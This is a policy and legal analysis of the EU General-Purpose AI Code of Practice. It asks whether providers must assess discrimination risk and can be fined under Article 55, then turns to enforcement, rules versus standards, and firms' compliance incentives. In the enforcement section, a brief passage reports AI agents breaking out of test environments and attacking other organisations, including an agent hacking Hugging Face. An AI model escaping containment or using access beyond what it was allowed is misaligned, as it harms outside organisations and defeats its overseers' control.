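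The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the risks that signatories had to assess. They now had to assess four "selected" risks. Appendix 1.2 listed "other types of risks for potential consideration", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The draft was open for comment until 30 March 2025, and many comments were about this appendix.

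Critics described the additional risks as voluntary or optional, which was not quite accurate because the draft imposed a conditional duty. Signatories "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The critics' reading was understandable, since signatories had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate", and the drafters' note referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

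### The dispute over the third draft

In late March 2025, several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament and the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. They objected that they had never intended to let providers choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class, and that the provider of a model in that class must assess every risk to the interests named in the definition of systemic risk. In their view, the Code's drafters had confused the test for classifying models with the test for deciding which risks to assess.

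This argument fits Article 51 well, since that article classifies models by their capabilities and impact, but it fits Article 3(65) less well, because there the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describe the risk and not the model. A court would start with the words the negotiators agreed to, and would probably give less weight to their later account of what they meant.

CDT had reached a similar conclusion a week earlier, but it relied more on the rest of the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the drafters' approach, a provider might have to report a case of mass discrimination even though it never had to assess that risk in advance. The Commission may also adopt its own rules in place of technical standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, so CDT found it strange that a code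 with the same gap would be acceptable. These points show that the legislators cared about fundamental rights at the level of models, which supports a generous reading of the condition in the definition but does not remove it.

In the draft, the chairs of the drafting groups gave two reasons for the change. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they considered the removed risks serious but "better addressed" through other legal rules, including the Act's rules on AI systems, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

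CDT's strongest argument is its reply on the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers a model provider only if the provider also runs such a service. The AI Act's risk-management duty for high-risk systems covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. In the recruitment example, each of the several hundred software firms could test its own product for bias, but none of them could retrain the underlying model. Their duties under the AI Act also haven't begun yet. Providers of products outside the high-risk class, such as an ordinary chatbot, may have no duty to assess discrimination.

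A third reason, which CDT's open letter attributes to the chairs' online explainer, was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by following a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The coalition, which included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, answered that only one of the companies' frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material. Basing the Code on existing practice would therefore preserve the gaps in that practice. The coalition also feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign.

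It also pointed out that independent assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified, so if a provider wrongly set discrimination aside, nobody else would be required to catch the mistake.

While the coalition wanted more risks on the compulsory list, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to some of those already there. Its comments, titled *EU AI Act*, criticised the decision to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". The company considered this a concern for smaller developers and others with few resources, and thought it conflicted with the aim of a Code that could keep up with the technology. Both Hugging Face and CDT disliked the draft's weaker transparency requirements, under which providers no longer had to publish their frameworks and model reports by default.

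*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the draft overly complex, inflexible and "beyond AI Act requirements". It argued that such provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. This is a reasonable concern about any long compulsory list, because a provider with twenty qualified testers will write scenarios and set tiers less thoroughly for fifteen risks than for four.

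The chairs kept their reading of the definition. In a statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk and ask the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

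### What the final wording changed

The final text appeared about two months late. The four compulsory risks were the same as in March, so the critics did not get discrimination and intimate images restored to the list, but other changes partly met their objections.

The most important change is to the duty to look for other risks. In the European Commission's March draft, a provider had to go beyond the four risks only where it could reasonably foresee that its model "will pose" another systemic risk, so a provider that never considered discrimination could claim not to have foreseen it. The final text makes "potential consideration" compulsory by requiring every signatory to compile a list of risks that "could" be systemic, starting from the five types and drawing on the examples.

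The final text is also stricter about risks that pass the test. The March draft made tiers optional for everything outside the four specified risks, whereas a provider can now avoid them only if they are unsuitable. This helps fundamental rights less than it appears to, because the final text also requires tiers to be defined in terms of capabilities. The March draft let providers define them by propensities or harmful outcomes alone, which would have suited discrimination better.

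In the appendices, the drafters added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of systemic risk. The contributing characteristics now include whether a risk grows with a model's reach, and the examples now include mental health and concentration of power. A provider or regulator who wants to treat discrimination as systemic can find more support in the final text than in the March draft.

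The condition that caused the dispute is almost unchanged. In March it was a proviso in the measure on selecting risks, and it is now the first essential characteristic in Appendix 1.2. Either version lets a provider set discrimination aside if it believes the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, but the provider must now list and analyse the risk first. A full assessment of discrimination is no more certain than before, but a provider that skips one should at least have a reason for doing so.

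The final text, like the March draft, requires the provider to describe its risk identification process in its model report to the AI Office. It does not expressly require the provider to list each rejected risk and the reason for rejecting it, but the provider must keep a record of its key decisions. The Office may therefore have to request that record to find out why a provider set discrimination aside.

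All three drafts stated that the absence of a specific measure in the Code "does not absolve" providers of their responsibility for systemic risks, but the final chapter omits this sentence. A voluntary code cannot change Article 55, so whether a provider can be fined for leaving out a risk still depends on the Act. But a provider that reads only the Code will no longer see the warning.

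## Can a provider be fined for not assessing a risk the Code does not specify?

The Commission had not fined any provider under Article 55 by early December 2026, so this answer relies on the legal texts. They suggest that the Commission could fine a provider that never considered large-scale discrimination, but would struggle to fine one that considered the risk and rejected it for good reasons.

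The case for a fine has five premises:

1. Article 55 obliges every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess possible systemic risks, whether or not it has signed the Code.
2. The definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and large-scale discrimination is such an effect.
3. The Code cannot narrow a duty that the Act imposes.
4. Following the Code helps a provider to demonstrate compliance but does not prove it.
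5. A provider that ignores a risk as well known as discrimination is at least negligent, which is enough for a fine.

The premises about the definition and about negligence are the most open to dispute.

### The duty covers "possible" risks

A provider's first defence would be that its model's bias is not a systemic risk, so it had nothing to assess. But Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A provider that never assessed a possible risk could therefore breach the article even if the risk turned out not to be systemic.

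The provider could reply that every risk is merely possible, so the word adds nothing. EU courts usually try to give each part of a provision some practical effect, a principle called *effet utile*. They also consider a law's purpose, and one purpose of the AI Act is to protect fundamental rights. Both considerations favour a duty to investigate doubtful risks. The provider's reply might still succeed, because legislators sometimes add words that change nothing.

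### Whether the risk meets the definition

The definition refers to fundamental rights, but it also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue that discrimination does not meet this condition because its older models were just as biased. Interpreting the definition in light of its purpose, or to ensure its practical effect (*effet utile*), cannot remove the condition. The words "fundamental rights" would still have some effect if discrimination were ignored, because some of the specified risks, such as harmful manipulation, also threaten those rights.

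The Commission would presumably have to prove an infringement before it could impose a fine, and it can gather evidence from the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to a model's source code and weights (its learned parameters). This access can include every level that the provider's own employees have, and can go further. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

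In the recruitment case, evaluators could give the model thousands of pairs of identical CVs under different names, then repeat the test with the provider's previous model. The provider's argument would fail if the newer model showed a larger gap in scores, but if the gap had shrunk, the Commission would have little to rely on except the number of people affected.

### What the Code and the Commission's guidance can change

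The Code is voluntary and cannot change Article 55, but the Commission has endorsed it, and many lawyers overstate what that endorsement means.

Under Article 56(6), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission can give the code "general validity" across the EU only through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under a set procedure. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Commission's endorsement of 1 August 2025 as an opinion, which is not an implementing act, although the law firm Latham & Watkins writes that the endorsement gave the Code general validity. Even an implementing act could not amend Article 55, because its function is to apply the regulation.

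The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have a similar limit. They explain how the Commission understands the Act, but the Court of Justice can disagree.

A provider that assessed only the four risks the Code specifies cannot defend itself by arguing that the Commission endorsed the Code, because the Code also requires signatories to look for other risks. That argument is a strong defence for a provider that has followed the whole Code, since EU law generally requires an authority to follow its published guidance unless it has good reasons to depart from it in a particular case.

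### A way to demonstrate compliance, not a presumption

The idea that the Code creates a presumption of conformity persists in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and in Martino Lena's opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). If it were correct, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption before it could fine a signatory.

Harmonised standards, not the Code, give providers a presumption of conformity. Under Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers "should be able to rely on codes of practice", while compliance with a suitable standard "should grant" the presumption. The Commission therefore has to consider a signatory's adherence to the Code as evidence, but may find it insufficient.

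Article 101 concerns breaches of the regulation, so the Commission cannot fine a provider merely for departing from the Code, or a signatory merely for breaking a commitment in it. A provider outside the Code has to show other adequate means of compliance, and a signatory that breaks a commitment would lose its main evidence of compliance with Article 55.

In practice, the difference between signatories and non-signatories may be small. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. A provider that rejected the Code may therefore still have to explain how its own methods compare with it.

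### How to interpret Measure 2.1

It therefore matters a good deal what the Code requires for a risk like discrimination. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) offers a method for working this out. It covers Commitment 8, under which a provider decides who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks.

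The report interprets the Code much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, examining the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also considers *effet utile* and proportionality, the principle that a duty should not demand more than its aim requires. From this analysis, it derives a set of priorities for providers and a checklist for allocating responsibilities. The report does not bind the AI Office, but it is a reasonable guide to how the Office might read the rest of the Code.

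Under Measure 2.1, signatories must list risks that "could" be systemic, and they "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination. "Could" is a low threshold, so a provider fairly clearly needs a reason to leave discrimination out. However, "draw upon" is looser than "include", and the wording doesn't require a full assessment of each example.

The surrounding text supports this reading. The recitals on precaution and good faith count against quickly dismissing a risk. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes that the final text dropped language playing down fundamental rights and requires providers to consider them when identifying risks. But the Code also separately lists four risks that signatories always assess, and this list would be pointless if they always had to assess the others too.

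One of the Code's objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess whether signatories comply. The Office can hardly do this if a provider rejects discrimination as a risk without disclosing its reasons. Signatories must already record their key decisions, and a reading based on the Code's purpose, rather than its wording alone, would extend that record to the reasons for rejecting a risk. Proportionality would limit the effort required. A page of argument might be enough for a model that only transcribes speech, while a model that hundreds of recruitment firms use would need test results.

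On this reading, a signatory must give the AI Office a reasoned decision about discrimination. If the decision is sound, the signatory has done what the Code requires, even without a full assessment.

### Negligence and the need for a clear legal basis

Article 101 allows a fine for breaching Article 55 only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A provider accused of negligence would probably appeal to legal certainty. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bars punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and EU law applies a related principle to administrative fines, which need a clear legal basis. The provider might argue that it could not have been negligent when academics, politicians and the Code's own drafters disagree about what a systemic risk is.

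Vagueness is a better defence for some providers than for others. Experts disagree about whether discrimination meets the definition of systemic risk, but hardly anyone claims that a provider can ignore the question. Recital 110 names discrimination, as does Appendix 1.1 of the Code, and the negotiators' public protest in March 2025 was partly about this risk. Vagueness is also a weaker excuse for a large AI company, which can afford legal advice and ask the AI Office, than for a small firm.

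| What the provider did | Breach of Article 55 | Intent or negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code, assessed the four specified risks and never considered discrimination | Likely | Likely, since the Code names the risk |
| Signed the Code, tested its old and new models for bias and found no increase | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Signed the Code and rejected the risk on a narrow reading of the definition, without tests | Possible, if a court prefers a broader reading | Doubtful, since experts disagree about the definition |
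| Did not sign and never considered discrimination | Likely | Arguable, since it never accepted the Code's examples |
| Found in its own tests that bias had grown and left this out of its assessment | Very likely | Likely intent, if the Commission obtains the tests |

Arguments from purpose and *effet utile* help the Commission less in justifying a fine than in arguing about the scope of the duty. A court can read a duty broadly when telling companies what to do in future, but it has reason to be more careful when deciding whether to punish them for past conduct.

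The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty by first stating its expectations explicitly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, and it will review the Code at least every two years. If the Office published guidance on when discrimination is specific to advanced capabilities, a provider that ignored it could no longer claim that it did not know what was expected.

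Article 101 also contains two grounds for a fine that depend less on the definition of systemic risk. One is giving a misleading answer to a request for information, so a provider that invented an assessment of discrimination would be in more danger of a fine than one that admitted it had none. The other is failing to comply with a measure the Commission has requested. If the Commission tested a model, found serious bias and told the provider to reduce it, the provider could still dispute whether the risk was systemic, but it would know what the Commission wanted.

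### From proceedings to a fine

A provider can defend itself before the Commission and then in court. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under it, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The answer can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. According to the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

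The time limits mostly favour the Commission. It has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. A missing assessment looks like a continuing breach, so the period might not start until the provider carries out the assessment or withdraws the model. A request for information about the conduct restarts the five years, up to a ten-year total. A continuing breach would also help the Commission answer objections based on legal certainty, because it could base the fine on the period since it gained its powers in August 2026. This doesn't apply to older models, which have a transition period until August 2027.

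In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and a breach must appear likely at first sight. This power is better suited to a model that is helping people attack hospitals than to one that has been marking down applicants for a year.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Until then, in Mätzler's experience, the Office's approach had been very cooperative.

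In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Virkkunen said the requests concerned protection against theft of the models, access for external evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations and the monitoring of models after release. She did not list the choice of risks to assess, although the Article 55 questions may have covered it. A provider that does not answer gets a second request and can then face a fine.

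The Commission has since focused on two incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices.

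*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers doubt this, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

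These would be the first proceedings about risk assessment under Article 55, but they would involve loss of control and cyber offence, which the Code specifies. A decision could clarify what negligence means and how much weight the Commission gives to the Code. It would probably not settle whether a provider has to assess discrimination.

The AI Office also has limited staff for finding gaps in providers' assessments. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the EU relies on providers' own declarations for the most demanding duties and needs the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena is also concerned that providers can make choices in a safety assessment, such as when to stop testing, without disclosing them as choices. Lena proposes that the Office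 keep a public list of the points at which providers make such choices, starting with risk identification. A provider that rejected discrimination as a risk to assess would then have to say so at a known point, and the Office could compare its reasons with those of other companies.

Without such a list, a case about discrimination would more likely start with a report from outside the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels the Office has opened for reports. Anyone can use the public complaint tool, including a rejected job applicant, but one applicant would rarely have enough evidence of a pattern. A recruitment software firm that builds on the model could use the channel for downstream providers. It could compare results across many applicants, and if its complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to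 hear its views before closing them. The whistleblower tool is for people who work with model providers, and they are the most likely to know whether a company tested for bias and what it did with the results.

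## Rules, standards and how vague wording changes what firms do

A provider has to decide how thoroughly to test its model for discrimination before any authority has told it how much testing is enough. Firms in other fields face the same problem when the law requires "reasonable" care or "fair" treatment of customers, and lawyers and economists have long argued about how firms respond.

### Rules and standards

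Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a driver can tell from her speedometer whether she is breaking it. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content only when someone applies it, so the driver has to guess whether a judge would later find 45 km/h reasonable on an icy road.

The AI Act contains both rules and standards. The presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities is a rule, and the duty in Article 55 to assess "possible systemic risks" is a standard. The Code's four specified risks combine the two. A signatory knows in advance that it must assess loss of control, for example, but it can only estimate what the AI Office will accept as adequate.

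Both rules and standards can be brief or detailed, though people often assume that rules are detailed and standards are brief. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how finely a law sorts different kinds of behaviour from when that sorting happens. A single national speed limit is a crude rule, and a table of limits for every road and type of vehicle is a detailed one. The Code's list of contributing characteristics, which has no fixed weights, is a detailed standard.

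### Vague, ambiguous, general and open-ended entries

The entries in a list of risks can be unclear in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A term is vague if competent readers cannot say in some cases whether it applies. The AI Act treats some "safety components" of products as high-risk systems. A program that controls a train's brakes is clearly a safety component, unlike one that chooses music for the dining car. A program that predicts when the brakes will need maintenance is harder to classify, because it is not part of the train but a fault it misses could cause an accident. Learning more about the program would not settle the question, because the doubt is about what "safety component" means. "Harmful manipulation" in the Code is vague in the same way, since there is no clear line between it and persuasion.

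A term is ambiguous if the reader has to choose between two or more distinct meanings. For example, "risk" in the Act's definition of systemic risk could mean a category or a level. An authority can remove an ambiguity by stating which meaning it uses. Vagueness is harder to remove, since each clarification tends to leave new borderline cases.

A general term can cover many different things without being unclear about any of them. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks" clearly covers nerve gas, smallpox and stolen reactor fuel, but it is hard for a provider to know where to start.

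The first list in Recital 110 is open-ended, so more examples could be added even if every existing one were precise. Appendix 1.4 of the Code is a closed list, but all four of its entries have unclear boundaries.

In the recruitment case, the word "discrimination" is fairly clear, since a model that marks down applicants for their names discriminates on any ordinary reading. The test for whether the risk counts as systemic is ambiguous. The AI Office could remove the ambiguity by confirming that providers should compare levels of risk between models, but it would still have to decide how large an increase is significant, which is a vague question.

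### When to settle the content in advance

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) examines at what stage it is cheapest to work out what a norm requires. With a rule, the lawmaker pays for this work once. With a standard, every firm pays for advice on what the norm probably means, and the authority pays again when it judges a case. The cheaper choice therefore depends heavily on how often the norm will apply.

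Suppose a sound test for bias in ranking job applicants costs 2 million euros to develop. The AI Office could develop and publish the test as a rule, or it could set a standard and leave providers to work out their own tests, at 500,000 euros per model. If only three models ever need testing, the standard is cheaper, at 1.5 million euros. If twenty do, the standard costs 10 million.

Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to follow a norm whose content they can learn cheaply. A firm that finds a standard too expensive to investigate will guess, and its conduct may have little to do with what a court would later require.

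This reasoning gives some support to a published test for discrimination, because the same question arises for every large language model and every company that builds on one. It gives less support to fixed tests for loss of control, because few companies train the most advanced models and the right test may change with each generation. The Code does roughly the opposite. It always requires providers to assess loss of control, and requires them to assess discrimination only under certain conditions. But its drafters were deciding which risks providers must always assess, and that requirement is valuable where a single failure could be catastrophic, even if nobody can yet specify the best method.

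Kaplow's analysis starts from the common view that a rule, once written, is more certain than a standard. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputes this for some fields. He accepts that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and not much money is at stake, but argues that broad principles can be more certain when the conduct is complex and changing and the economic interests are large.

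Detailed rules in such a field leave gaps, and well-advised firms find them. The regulator adds rules to close the gaps, the new rules interact with the old ones, and eventually even specialists struggle to predict how the rules apply to a new product. A principle such as "do not mislead investors" leaves many cases in doubt, but a firm planning an elaborate way around it can be fairly sure it will lose.

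The computing threshold in the AI Act is much more certain for finished models than for planned ones. A provider can calculate today whether its model is above the threshold, but cannot know whether the Commission will change the number within two years.

Braithwaite prefers a binding principle supported by non-binding rules, with regulators and firms regularly discussing what both mean. The AI Act resembles this, since Article 55 sets a binding duty and a voluntary Code makes it more specific. The arrangement works only if firms believe the regulator will enforce the principle against a firm that has followed the rules but missed their point.

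### How many cases a real list leaves unclear

One way to test whether a list of risk categories is too vague is to give people real cases and count how many they cannot place in a category.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) did this with the draft of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. It took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, spread across ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and legal work. For each one it asked whether the system counted as AI under the draft, whether the Act would apply to it, whether it would be prohibited and whether it would be high-risk.

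| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The share of high-risk systems could have been from 18% to 58%, depending on how authorities decided the unclear cases. The European Commission had estimated 5% to 15%.

The unclear cases were unevenly distributed. In human resources, nine of ten systems were high-risk and only one was unclear, because the draft named uses such as recruitment directly. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Many of these doubts concerned an entry on law enforcement, which covered systems used by or "on behalf of" the authorities. Banks are legally required to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that uses AI to do this is acting on the authorities' behalf.

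In another case, Linde, a supplier of industrial gases, used AI to predict how much carbon dioxide each pub would need and to plan deliveries. The draft covered systems that allocate work based on people's individual behaviour. Linde's system determined the drivers' routes, but it analysed the behaviour of pub owners and their customers.

The 40% reflects more than vagueness. Some of the doubts came from ambiguity, since "critical infrastructure" could have had its European or national meaning. Others came from descriptions of the systems that lacked detail, as the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges. In appliedAI's discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases also looked likely to be low-risk. appliedAI has an interest in simpler regulation, although it published its cases so that others could check them.

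The figure is also dated, because the final Act added an exemption, in Article 6(3), that was not in the draft. In 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final text to 628 German AI start-ups, using a language model and human reviewers, and could not classify 69 of them, or 11%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later study counted companies by their riskiest use and the earlier one counted systems. The later study's unclear cases also came partly from missing information. One was a battery-monitoring platform whose class depends on whether customers use it for a safety function.

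Practitioners still find the AI Act's final text difficult. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. Researchers watched 11 employees, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine named the question about whether other EU product laws applied. The term "safety component" caused problems in the observed sessions. The AI Act defines it differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation, so an engineer who knows the other definition could misclassify a system without noticing. A count of doubtful cases would miss that error.

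Guidance can reduce these problems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on which it consulted until July 2026, give practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have no comparable examples for the conditional risks in the Code.

Unclear entries also affect firms' decisions. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would treat a system as high-risk to be safe. Vendors also told it that customers were very reluctant to use AI if there was any chance the system was high-risk. These are industry reports, not measurements, but they suggest that some firms do more than the law requires and others avoid using the system altogether.

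### How uncertainty changes a firm's effort

John Calfee and Richard Craswell found that vague wording can lead firms to do more as well as less. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, models a firm that must choose its behaviour before it knows what standard a court will apply. One example is a railway deciding how much to spend on preventing sparks from setting fire to fields. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), an article by the same authors that later work often cites, develops the argument.

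Uncertainty has two effects on such a firm. The firm might escape punishment even if it takes few precautions, which weakens its incentive to take them. But each extra precaution also makes a court less likely to find it liable, which strengthens its incentive to do more than the court will probably demand. The second effect tends to be stronger when uncertainty is moderate, so firms overcomply. When uncertainty is great, the first is stronger and they undercomply.

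A simple numerical example shows why. Let x be the effort a provider puts into assessing its model for discrimination, where each unit costs 1 and could stand for a month's work by a small testing team. The provider has to pay a penalty D if x is below the regulator's threshold. It does not know the threshold, but believes it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of s. A larger s stands for vaguer wording.

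If F(x) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than x, then 1 − F(x) is the probability of a penalty, and the provider's expected cost is

x + D(1 − F(x)).

The provider should add effort as long as one more unit reduces the expected penalty by more than 1. It should then compare the result with the cost of making no effort.

| Penalty D | Spread s | Effort at which more work stops paying | Expected cost at that effort | Expected cost of no effort | Best choice of x |
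|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.9 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 7 | 13.6 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| 13 | 4 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 0 |

If the provider knew for certain that the threshold was 10, it would choose exactly 10 in every row. With a spread of 1 and a penalty of 20, it chooses 12. The twelfth unit of effort costs 1 and reduces the chance of a penalty from about 16% to 2%, which saves 2.7 in expected penalties. A thirteenth unit would save only 0.4.

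With a spread of 4, the threshold may well be 14 or 15, so the provider goes up to 14.7. With a spread of 7, the threshold could be almost anywhere, so no single unit of effort lowers the chance of a penalty much. Each of the first six units costs more than it saves, and the provider does best by doing nothing, even though it then faces a 92% chance of a penalty.

The mean threshold is 10 in all five rows, so the regulator is equally strict on average. Calfee and Craswell likewise argue in general terms that errors equally likely in both directions do not cancel out in their effect on firms.

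The change from overcompliance to no compliance is also abrupt. With a penalty of 20, the provider's best effort is still about 14.5 at a spread of 6, and it falls to zero just above that. With a penalty of 13, it falls to zero at a spread of about 1.4. The same wording could therefore make one firm very careful and lead another, which expects a smaller penalty, to ignore the risk.

The expected penalty also depends on the chance that the regulator examines the model. A fine of 40 becomes an expected penalty of 20 if the provider expects the AI Office to examine half of all models, and about 13 if it expects a third. With a spread of 4, that difference alone cuts the provider's effort from 14.7 units to none. The size of the AI Office's evaluation team may therefore matter as much as the maximum fine.

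### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average cost. A cautious firm will often make more effort, but one that dreads the worst outcome could have an even stronger reason to do nothing. In the row with a spread of 7, a provider that chose 13.6 units would still face a 30% chance of a penalty, which would bring its total cost to 33.6. A provider that does nothing never pays more than 20. For the largest AI companies, risk neutrality is a fair approximation when the penalty is a fine of 3% of turnover, but a worse one when the Commission could take a model off the market.

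The model also has a fixed penalty, however small the breach. Calfee and Craswell show that if the fine instead starts near zero for a slight breach and rises in step with the extra harm, uncertainty leads only to undercompliance, because a firm that narrowly misses the threshold pays almost nothing.

A penalty that grows with the breach also removes the sudden drop to zero. If the provider in the example paid 4 for each unit by which it fell short, its optimal effort would rise steadily with vagueness, from 10.7 at a spread of 1 to 14.7 at a spread of 7. If it paid only 1.25 per unit, its optimal effort would fall gradually, from 9.2 to 4.1. Article 101 lies between a fixed penalty and one that grows with the breach, because it links the fine to the gravity of the breach but doesn't guarantee a small fine for a slight one.

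Damage to a provider's reputation adds to the penalty even if the regulator does nothing. A provider could lose more customers over a newspaper investigation into biased hiring than over a fine. This threat is stronger for risks that outsiders can check. A recruitment firm can compare scores for pairs of identical CVs, but it can hardly check how a provider assessed the risk of losing control of a model. Providers also rarely start from zero, because their researchers have concerns of their own and customers ask questions, so "no effort" in the table is best read as no effort beyond what the company would make anyway.

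Finally, real providers can ask the regulator questions, unlike the firm in the model, and each clear answer reduces the spread. They have a strong reason to ask. With a penalty of 20 and a spread of 4, the firm in the model expects to pay 17.1, so it would be better off with a known threshold of 17 than with an unknown one that averages 10.

Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. They argue that uncertainty hurts even risk-neutral firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger breaches are more likely to lead to action (as they explain in a 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog). The AI Office has published no guidance on conditional risks, but it prefers dialogue, so providers may be able to get guidance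 informally. A company that benefits from a private answer has little reason to share it, so uncertainty could fall for large signatories and stay high for everyone else.

### Creative and symbolic compliance

In the calculation, effort always reduces the risk to the public. Firms can also spend money on looking compliant.

Firms can obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, which Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call creative compliance. They studied it in company accounts. UK law used to define a subsidiary partly by whether the parent owned more than half of its shares. A company could keep debt out of its group accounts without breaking this rule by putting the debt in a business that it controlled by other means but owned exactly half of. Parliament later added a broader test based on actual influence.

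Creative compliance depends on a precise line that a firm can stay just inside. A provider that wanted to avoid the AI Act's presumption could stop training just below 10^25 operations. One that wanted to avoid the safeguards for a risk tier could define the tier as the ability to carry out a cyberattack with no human help, knowing that its model still needs a person to approve one step. A vague standard makes this harder because the provider doesn't know exactly where the limit is. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, lists preventing creative compliance among the claimed benefits of broad principles.

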